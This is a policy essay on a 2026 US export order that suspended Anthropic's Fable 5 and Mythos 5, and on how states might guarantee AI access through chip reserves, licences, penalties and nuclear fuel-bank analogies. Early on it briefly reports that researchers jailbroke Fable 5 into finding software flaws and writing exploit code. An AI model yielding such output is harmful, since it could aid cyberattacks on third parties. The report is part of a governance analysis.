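On 9 June, Anthropic released two newer versions of Claude that shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so only a few trusted partners received it. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and violations carried civil and criminal penalties.

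Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. They were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. In Nairobi time, the letter arrived at 12:21 on Saturday morning, and users had lost the models by 7 a.m. Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost the models too, so buying through them would not have helped. Anthropic's other models kept working.

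The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An American official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

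Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It later found that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model.

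Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, and he named CAISI, the government's testing centre, as the place where such assessments happen. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that even the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak, though the government may have known more than it published.

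### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department can privately tell one company that it now needs an export licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, a legal journal. Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls to restrict access to a particular AI model. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026), which helps explain how the government could act so quickly.

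It is less clear whether the letter was lawful. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied his ban to the whole world. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt counts as an export. A user in Nairobi receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could argue that users might distil the model from its answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude finished software, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it.

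Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that explains how to carry out a cyberattack might count as such information. This reasoning would support a ban on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

Neither Congress nor the courts could act fast enough to help customers. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking for his evidence, his criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, when the models had already been off for eleven days.

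### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The shutdown lasted almost 19 days. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's foreign partners.

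The model returned slightly more restrictive. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic negotiated the terms with Washington, so a Kenyan hospital would have had no say in them.

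The government limited a second model without issuing an order. In late June it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. In its announcement, OpenAI objected to making this process the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including partners abroad. A White House official said the company had never needed permission, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. An access guarantee that protected states only against formal bans would not have covered this delay.

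Allied governments had little influence over either decision. President Emmanuel Macron of France met Amodei at the G7 summit in June, where European leaders also met President Trump and AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the talks did not cover the directive and reached no firm conclusion. It also argues that the shutdown strengthened the case for home-grown and open-weight models. No foreign state had provoked the order. A recipient can therefore keep every promise and still lose access because of a quarrel between a developer and the developer's own government.

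### Refusing to sell new chips

The US government can stop chip shipments just as abruptly. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on inventory and orders it could no longer use. But Chinese companies could keep running the H20s they already had. In July the government said it would allow sales again.

Exporters have needed a US licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, but exporters still need licences for some other countries. Kenya isn't one of them, but a commerce secretary could add it.

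If that happened, Kenya's 1,000 H100s would keep working, and Kenya might not notice the loss until it needed replacements. A state whose chips were still on order would be much worse off, because it would have a building but no chips. A compute guarantee is therefore riskiest for the recipient in the first few years, unless the supplier delivers most of the chips at the start.

### Withdrawing cloud time

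Rented chips are as easy to cut off as an API. If Kenya's 1,000 chips were in Ireland, the cloud company could lock Kenya's engineers out within minutes. Kenya would keep only the data and weights it had already copied home.

In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. Indian law had not required the cutoff, so a customer of a multinational company can be exposed to the laws of every country where that company operates.

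RUSI notes that Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. That could deter an order, but a lawsuit would keep the service running only if a judge quickly blocked the order. The United States may also extend its export controls to more remote use. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would apply the controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use.

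### Withholding updates and spare parts

A chip maker could also stop supporting chips that a state already owns. The installed software would still work, so a hospital could keep using the same model. Problems would start when a new model needed newer software or someone discovered a security flaw.

Software support eventually ends even without a dispute. In August 2025, Nvidia released a version of CUDA, its programming software for AI chips, that no longer supported the V100, launched in 2017. Owners could keep using older versions. Developers typically stop using a leading chip for frontier training after 3.9 years, well before the eight years at which the V100 lost support, so losing updates would probably hurt a training laboratory sooner than a simple question-answering service.

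Broken parts are a more immediate problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faulty chips or chip memory caused roughly 200 of them, or about one fault per year for every 12 chips. The rate of permanent failure is probably lower, since a restart clears some faults, but it could be higher in a hot building with unreliable power.

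The table shows what would happen to Kenya's 1,000 chips if Kenya could get no replacements. The last column compares the surviving chips with a new cluster bought for the same money, assuming performance per dollar keeps doubling every 2.5 years.

| Years without supplies | Chips left if 2% fail each year | Chips left if 8% fail each year | Computing power against a new cluster, at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
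| 1 | 980 | 920 | 70% |
| 3 | 941 | 779 | 34% |
| 5 | 904 | 659 | 16% |

After five years, the cluster would compare poorly with a new one but could still be very useful. Running the 100-billion-parameter model used earlier, 659 chips could process about 57 billion tokens a day, more than five times the example access quota. Old chips can be useful to rich companies too. Amin Vahdat, a Google executive, said in 2025 that Google was still fully using AI chips seven or eight years old.

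These figures hold only if the rest of the equipment keeps working. A failed network switch or cooling pump could stop dozens of working chips at once. The MIRI draft would also keep Kenya from stripping broken chips for parts, so a state worried about a cutoff would want its own stock of spares, including power supplies and network equipment.

### Location checks and remote disabling

The US government wants to know where exported chips are because smugglers can move them. One way to check is to time a chip's reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip delay.

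If a server in Nairobi gets a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres. If a busy network delays the reply to 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,000 kilometres away, a range that includes several other countries. An honest operator with a slow connection could therefore fail to prove where its chips were. A cluster that Kenya had disconnected for privacy could not reply at all.

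Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law. A location check doesn't stop a chip from working, but a supplier could refuse spare parts to an operator whose chips failed the check.

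Remote disabling would be much more powerful. In a 2024 proposal, the researcher James Petrie described chips that need a signed licence to keep running at full speed. Each licence would cover a certain amount of use, and the chip would slow down or stop once the licence ran out. The supplier could therefore cut off a chip by declining to issue the next licence, without sending a shutdown command.

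Such a licence could also help enforce a compute cap. At 20% utilisation, Kenya's 1,000 chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days of answering questions. A licence for that amount would give Kenya at most three months of normal service after a cutoff. But it would also allow a training run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors would still have to check what the chips were doing.

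Nvidia says its current chips have no kill switch. Its security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that adding one would give hackers and hostile governments a dangerous weakness to exploit. This objection is weaker against a licence that expires after a year, which gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a command that works at any moment. But an attacker who stole the signing key could still unlock chips, and a software error could stop them all on the same day. Petrie's design would use firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, so a supplier might be able to add it to some existing chips in an update. A cautious state might then refuse security updates it needed.

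### Speed, recovery and lasting loss

For a state like Kenya, the main kinds of cutoff would compare roughly as follows:

| What the supplier withdraws | Time until users notice | What still works the next day | Time to recover once supply resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model served through an API | Minutes to hours | Other models | Hours |
| Rented chips abroad | Minutes to days | Models and data already copied home | Hours, or months if another customer has taken the chips |
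| New chips | Months or years | All installed chips | Months |
| Software updates | Months, or sooner if a serious flaw appears | All installed chips | Days |
| Spare parts | Weeks to months | All chips that haven't failed | Weeks |
| Licences to run the chips | Minutes to months, depending on the licence | Chips with time left on their licences | Minutes to days |

An API cutoff is the fastest kind to start and among the fastest to reverse. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, users didn't have to install anything. By contrast, if Kenya lost its chip supply for three years, its cluster would end up worth about a third of a new one, and it might wait months for deliveries once supply resumed.

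The harm from losing a model also changes over time in a different way from the harm of losing chip supplies. A hospital that lost Fable 5 would have suffered most on the first day, before its staff had switched to another model. Without a cap, it might have an open model as good as the lost one within eight to ten months, though the best closed models would have improved by then. Under an unequal cap, such a substitute might not appear, and the gap could still be growing five years later. A cluster that stops receiving new chips loses almost nothing at first, but its losses grow steadily. Chips therefore protect a state much better against a short political dispute than against a long embargo, and a state choosing between the guarantees should consider which of these worries it more.

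The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The June shutdown is a partial counterexample, since Anthropic's control of its own servers was enough to cut off access worldwide. The argument fits open-weight models much better, because an order to stop publishing new weights would not affect copies already running in Nairobi.

### National chips that call a foreign model

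A state that owns a large cluster can still lose its AI service overnight if the service relies on a model reached through an API. Suppose Kenya ran its hospital software on the 1,000 chips in Nairobi, but the software sent every medical question to Fable 5 through the API. On the morning of 13 June, every request to Fable would have failed, even though the chips still worked.

This dependence can be hard to see. A ministry may buy an application from a Kenyan company without knowing that it calls a foreign model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies affected by the shutdown to trace direct and indirect connections. It warns that some software automatically adopts a developer's newest model, so a customer could have started to depend on Fable 5 in the three days before the ban.

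For its chips to offer any protection, Kenya would need an open-weight model already loaded on them, software that could switch to it, and enough free capacity. If a training run were using all the chips, someone would have to save and stop it. Doctors would need to test the replacement model on their own cases beforehand, because instructions written for Fable might work badly with another model.

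## What would make either guarantee credible

A state that joins a compute cap stops training large models soon after it signs, but it receives access or chips over many years, and the supplier could decide to stop delivering them at any time.

Suppose South Korea closes a national frontier project in return for ten years of access to American models. In the first year its engineers are still in Seoul and its chips are new, so it could restart the project within months if the US government broke its promise. By the fifth year many of the engineers have left for other work, and the chips are older than the ones developers normally use for frontier training. The US government knows this, so South Korea's threat to restart the project deters it much less.

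*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' incentives at signing may depend heavily on how far the leading state is ahead of its closest rival, and estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. An unequal cap would widen the gap between licensed developers and everyone else, so a bargain that looked fair at first would favour the supplier more each year. Forethought worries about an extreme version, in which the United States builds superintelligence and no longer needs its allies' support.

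According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), an actor commits itself by making it impossible or harmful to itself to break its word, and the commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Signing a treaty does little to commit a supplier that is a great power, because no court can force it to pay. Recipients therefore need a way to make stopping supply harmful to the supplier, or to reduce their own losses if it stops.

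### What each side loses if supply stops

A supplier's leverage is the difference between what the recipient would lose if supply stopped and what the supplier would lose. Suppose Kenya's quota of 10 billion tokens a day is worth $1 million a day to its hospitals and ministries. At the list price of Claude Fable 5.2, the developer earns about $144,000 a day from it. The table shows what a 90-day cutoff would cost each side:

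| Kenya's fallback | Kenya's loss | Supplier's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 million | $13 million | $77 million |
| Open model that preserves 80% of the value, after ten days of switching | $26 million | $13 million | $13 million |
| The same model, tested beforehand, after one day | $19 million | $13 million | $6 million |
| Open model that preserves only 40%, after ten days | $58 million | $13 million | $45 million |

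Kenya would do better to grant any concession costing it less than $90 million if it had no fallback, but only those costing less than $19 million if it had a tested one. The last row shows what could happen if the open model fell much further behind after several years of an unequal cap.

The fallback would need about 120 H100s, which cost $2.1 million a year to rent. Even if switching to it took ten days, it would pay for itself if the chance of a 90-day cutoff were above roughly 3% a year. It would also help Kenya in negotiations, even if no cutoff ever came.

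The supplier's loss is probably smaller than the table shows. In a shortage, the developer could sell the freed chip time to someone else, and the government that ordered the cutoff might lose nothing. With guaranteed compute, the threat of a cutoff is much weaker at first, because Kenya would lose almost nothing in the first 90 days without new chips.

### What governments promised about nuclear fuel

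Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Most reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains up to 5% of the isotope uranium-235. The same kind of plant that makes this fuel can enrich uranium to the much higher levels needed for a bomb. States with enrichment plants would therefore like others to buy fuel instead of making it, and the buyers want to know what happens if the sellers stop selling.

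Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. It doesn't mention enrichment, and governments still dispute whether the right covers it. It also doesn't guarantee any particular amount of fuel, much as Miotti's draft treaty doesn't guarantee any particular share of the benefits of AI.

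A supplier can change the terms of a guarantee after agreeing to it, as India learned. In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to states that kept some of their nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The restriction applied to existing agreements, including India's. American shipments stopped, and each country thought the other had broken its word. France took over as supplier in 1982.

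In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites, called for a new system of assured supply. About a dozen proposals followed, and four arrangements came out of them:

| Arrangement | What it holds | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank in Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | The IAEA |
| Russian reserve at Angarsk | About 120 tonnes | Russia, which has authorised the IAEA to transfer the fuel |
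| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes | The US government |
| British Nuclear Fuel Assurance | No fuel, only a promise not to interrupt enrichment contracts | The British government |

The British promise most resembles an access guarantee, since the recipient holds nothing if the promise fails. The bank in Kazakhstan is more like a reserve of chips. NTI, the American non-profit whose $50 million pledge started the project, says the bank is the first of its kind outside any single country's control.

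Jawerth reports in *Fully Stocked and Operational* that donors pledged $150 million to set up the IAEA's uranium bank and run it until 2036. Its uranium could fill the core of one large reactor or provide three refuellings. The commercial market supplies more than 380 refuellings a year, so the bank could replace less than 1% of them. The bank is deliberately small because the IAEA doesn't want to distort the market.

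Rauf (2015) lists four conditions for releasing fuel. A power station's supply must have failed, and the state must be unable to buy fuel from anyone else. The state must have accepted IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material and be complying with the rules. It must also have signed a supply agreement and paid the full cost of replacing the fuel.

The first condition is hard to judge. The bank was meant for political cutoffs, not commercial disputes, but Pierre Goldschmidt, a former deputy head of the IAEA, pointed out in a review of an early version of the plan, *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), that the agency doesn't know what fuel contracts say. Contracts usually leave disputes to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. Goldschmidt also thought the test of good behaviour was too weak, because a state could pass it if no *declared* material had gone missing, even if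 inspectors had found undeclared material and still had questions about it.

Some supplier states argued that the IAEA would need their consent before passing on uranium they had sold to it. The agency's staff objected because a reserve that depends on the original supplier's permission offers little protection against that supplier. A reserve of American chips or model weights would raise the same issue, since American export rules could apply to them wherever they were.

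No state had asked the IAEA's uranium bank for fuel by August 2024, almost five years after it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The bank may have discouraged supply cutoffs, or the market may have worked well enough without it. The IAEA had always expected states to use the bank rarely.

### Why some states still enrich uranium

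Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan and Pakistan had small enrichment plants in 2015, by Rauf's count. Their reasons differed. Japan imports most of its energy and had many reactors to supply. Brazil also wanted fuel for a nuclear submarine, and its leaders remembered that the United States had stopped taking firm orders for enriched uranium in 1974. Iran had bought into a French-led enrichment plant in the 1970s but never received its share of the uranium after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials have often cited this as a reason to enrich at home, but an enrichment plant also brought Iran closer to a possible weapon, so the grievance is at best part of the explanation.

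The United Arab Emirates made the opposite choice. In a binding 2009 agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. It planned only a few reactors, so enriching its own uranium would have been expensive, and it wanted American cooperation when suspicion of Iran was high. It then signed fuel contracts with six companies, including British, French and Russian ones. The United States also promised that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East would get better terms.

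Early plans for fuel banks would have required every recipient to give up enrichment, as the Emirates did. Many developing countries objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Kazakhstan Approved as Fuel Bank Site* (2015), and the IAEA left their right to enrich intact. The drafters of a compute cap couldn't make the same concession, because the treaty's purpose is to limit training. They would need to offer something closer to the Emirates' deal, with several suppliers and a promise of equal terms.

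### Where the comparison fails

A reactor typically runs for a year or more between refuellings, and its owner can store spare fuel for many years. The bank's first shipment took more than four weeks to get from France to Kazakhstan. Most reactor owners could tolerate that delay, but a hospital that loses access to an AI model has no stored answers to use while it waits.

Models also go out of date. The uranium the bank received in 2019 is as useful as ever, but GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year, would be no help to a hospital today. Chips fall in between, because they keep working for years but lose value compared with new ones.

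AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly against the comparison with nuclear technology. AI has far more uses, and nothing in AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, since smugglers can move chips and better algorithms can partly replace them. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. That gradual increase helps recipients, because a slightly worse model can still do many of the same tasks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, thinks the comparison is still useful, partly for its warnings about approaches that failed.

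### Rival suppliers

A state could buy from both American and Chinese developers. If each had an independent 10% chance of stopping supply in a given year, there would be a 1% chance of both stopping in the same year.

However, the two risks may not be independent. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the treaty together, so a state that quarrelled with them could lose both suppliers at once. If the two countries did not cooperate, their rivalry could have the same effect. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that sees advanced AI as a decisive military advantage has reason to keep its best systems from third countries.

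Buying from both sides also takes skill and can annoy both. Kazakhstan has attracted American and Chinese investment but is in a "very precarious spot", according to Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026). Chatham House, a British think tank, considers this strategy best suited to countries such as Singapore and Japan, which have the experts to combine different systems and face no immediate threat to their existence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve a real choice if they act together. But an unequal cap that licensed only one project would remove that choice.

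### Penalties

A supplier could deposit money that it would lose by breaking its promise. Suppose the United States put $100 million in a Swiss bank, which would pay Kenya $1.1 million for each day of a wrongful cutoff. In the example above, this would cover Kenya's whole loss for 90 days and raise the supplier's loss to more than $110 million. But a government that wanted a military base might think the base was worth more than that. Someone would also have to rule that the cutoff was wrongful, which is the problem Goldschmidt found in the fuel bank.

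In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues ask the G7 for "enforceable guarantees" of access to AI. They want binding access rights, clauses that keep services running, shared public infrastructure and a wider range of suppliers. Their proposal names no court or penalty, so it leaves open how anyone would enforce the guarantees.

A rule of equal treatment might deter a supplier more than a fine would. The treaty could let the United States withdraw a model from Kenya for safety reasons only if it also withdrew the model from American customers. The US government would then have to anger its own companies and voters to put pressure on Kenya. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it couldn't tell them apart, and access returned within three weeks. Anger among American customers may have helped, though nobody has shown that it did. Better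 identity checks would make it easier to cut off only foreigners next time.

The treaty could also release recipients from the cap if suppliers stopped delivering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the related point that two rival powers have less to gain from breaking an agreement first if each can respond at once when the other breaks it. A large coalition might be able to threaten such a response, but Kenya could not, because it would need years to train a competitive model. Releasing recipients would also weaken the cap for everyone, including states that had kept their promises.

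### Neutral operators and reserve compute

An international agency could run a shared data centre and decide who uses it, as the IAEA does with its uranium bank in Kazakhstan. The location would still matter. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China before it could rely on the bank. A data centre in Switzerland would similarly depend on American chips and software updates. Its operator would need advance permission to serve any eligible state, even one in dispute with Washington.

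A reserve for AI could cost about as much as the fuel bank. At the rates used earlier, serving Kenya's quota from a model with 500 billion active parameters takes about 600 H100s. A reserve that could serve three such states at once would need about 1,800, which would cost $90 million at $50,000 each. Researchers could use the chips in normal times if they agreed to stop during an emergency. The operator would have to replace the chips every few years, and it would need a good open-weight model or weights held in escrow.

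That reserve would be far too small for a cutoff like the one in June. Fuel disputes have usually involved one buyer at a time, so a small stock can protect many reactors. But a single American order could affect every foreign user at once. If 50 states each needed 600 chips, the reserve would have to hold 30,000 chips, which would cost $1.5 billion. A smaller reserve would need an agreed order of priority, perhaps with hospitals and emergency services first.

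### Chokepoints held by recipients

Some recipients make things that the suppliers need. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Chatham House recommends that middle powers concentrate on one or two such specialities, protect them from foreign takeovers, and exchange them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. It also recommends that the agreements state when either side may suspend them.

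Forethought proposes a similar exchange of chips for access to frontier AI. Allies would keep supplying the United States, but would threaten to supply China instead if the United States refused them access. They might eventually demand the means to destroy American data centres, to stop the United States from breaking the deal once it had superintelligence. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this. Forethought also suggests gentler steps, such as hosting data centres in return for access and buying shares in the leading developers.

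These threats take effect slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, American developers could keep using the chips they had and chip factories could keep using their existing machines, whereas a developer can cut off an API in minutes. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* warns that the United States could also retaliate by imposing tariffs, sharing less intelligence or blocking chip exports. ASML itself relies on light sources that its subsidiary makes in California.

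A supplier might also ignore its own interests. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) argues that American officials didn't seriously consider their allies when they restricted Fable 5, and that economic incentives cannot reliably bind such a government. He expects Washington to break up hostile coalitions by offering individual members data centres or exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, members could commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance and forfeit their stake if they left.

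Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, rejects the whole strategy. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she argues that if Europe ties its industry to American AI companies, they will gain even more control over it. Her warning applies most to deals in which Europe hands over industrial data and adapts its factories to one developer's models. Europe would then lose more than the developer if the relationship ended, so the deal would increase American leverage.

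A cap would change how much leverage these chokepoints provide. If the treaty limited chip production, the United States would need fewer new machines, so a threat to withhold them would matter less. But the cap would depend on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to keep chips and equipment away from states outside the treaty. The four countries could threaten to stop enforcing their export controls, which would worry any government that considered the cap essential.

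Kenya has no comparable chokepoint, but it could benefit from those of other states through a clause like the one the Emirates obtained. Any better terms the Netherlands won would then also apply to Kenya. The Netherlands might object to sharing terms it had bargained for, unless it needed Kenya's vote or wanted a larger coalition.

### Preparing for different futures

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that a country's best strategy depends on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead those models are of open-source and other cheap alternatives. They describe four possible worlds.

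In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States has the means and motive to restrict access, and a place in the AI supply chain may be a middle power's best protection. Judging by their names, the other worlds are "Tiered Access" (slow progress, large gap), "Transform or Die" (fast progress, small gap), and "Adopt for Advantage" (slow progress, small gap). The world could move between these scenarios over time, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider supply-chain leverage valuable in nearly all of them.

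A strict equal cap would tend to slow progress and keep the gap small. Access would then be easy to replace, and a state might care more about having enough chips to run the models. An unequal cap would preserve a large gap by law, which would make access much more valuable and a threat to withdraw it much more powerful. A state that doesn't know which cap will last would want some protection against both outcomes.

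Leicht's mix of imports and a national model below the frontier would offer that. Governments would sign broad agreements with foreign developers, and companies would buy access under those agreements. He warns that national model projects can fail slowly, because each reassuring report gives ministers a reason to wait another year before securing imports. He also thinks that a country that ran its whole economy on its own models and chips would go broke before any cutoff came.

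Building a true substitute would cost far more than a fallback. Leicht's *The Moonshot* gives a rough estimate of $500 billion over four years for a joint frontier project, including $275 billion to $300 billion for about 3 million chips and their data centres. Countries outside the core group could contribute money in return for guaranteed access. An unequal cap would forbid the project, so once its members signed, they could no longer threaten to build it. They would therefore need to settle penalties and delivery dates with the supplier before signing.

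### When a supplier must be able to stop

A supplier has good reason to reject a guarantee it could never suspend. If a recipient secretly started a banned training run, the supplier would have to keep serving it and might have to keep sending it chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on the threat of cutting off supply through a ban on chip imports, which Belfield thinks would work because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. But the threat would do little to stop a state that could finish a banned run in a month on chips it already had.

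Protecting honest recipients also weakens the penalty for cheating. Suppose Kenya's government thinks a banned run is worth $40 million, and the penalty is 90 days without access. With no fallback, the penalty costs Kenya $90 million, so the run isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above 44%. With a tested fallback, the penalty costs $19 million, and the run would be worthwhile even if Kenya were certain to be caught. The supplier would have to withhold access for more than six months for the penalty to exceed $40 million.

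A neutral operator could reduce this conflict by opening its reserve to states that had lost supply unfairly and closing it to those that had broken the cap. Kenya could fall back on its own chips even if it had broken the cap, so suppliers would prefer an international reserve, while recipients would feel safer with their own chips.

The treaty also needs a default for when the facts are unclear. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A compute treaty could protect recipients with the opposite default. The supplier could suspend access immediately, but service would resume after 14 days unless an independent panel confirmed the breach. A wrongful suspension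 would then cost Kenya about $4 million with a tested fallback and $14 million without one.

Some services could continue even for a state that had broken the rules. A hospital's quota on an older model would do little to help a banned training run, and cutting it off would punish patients for their government's decision. The supplier could first suspend access to frontier models and shipments of new chips, while inspectors shut down the cluster used for the run.

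How much a supplier needs the power to suspend a guarantee also depends on the recipient. A state with no large cluster can't carry out a banned training run at home, so a supplier could safely promise it access that only serious misuse would interrupt. A state with 100,000 chips could undermine the cap far more, so its supplier would have good reason to insist on the right to stop deliveries.
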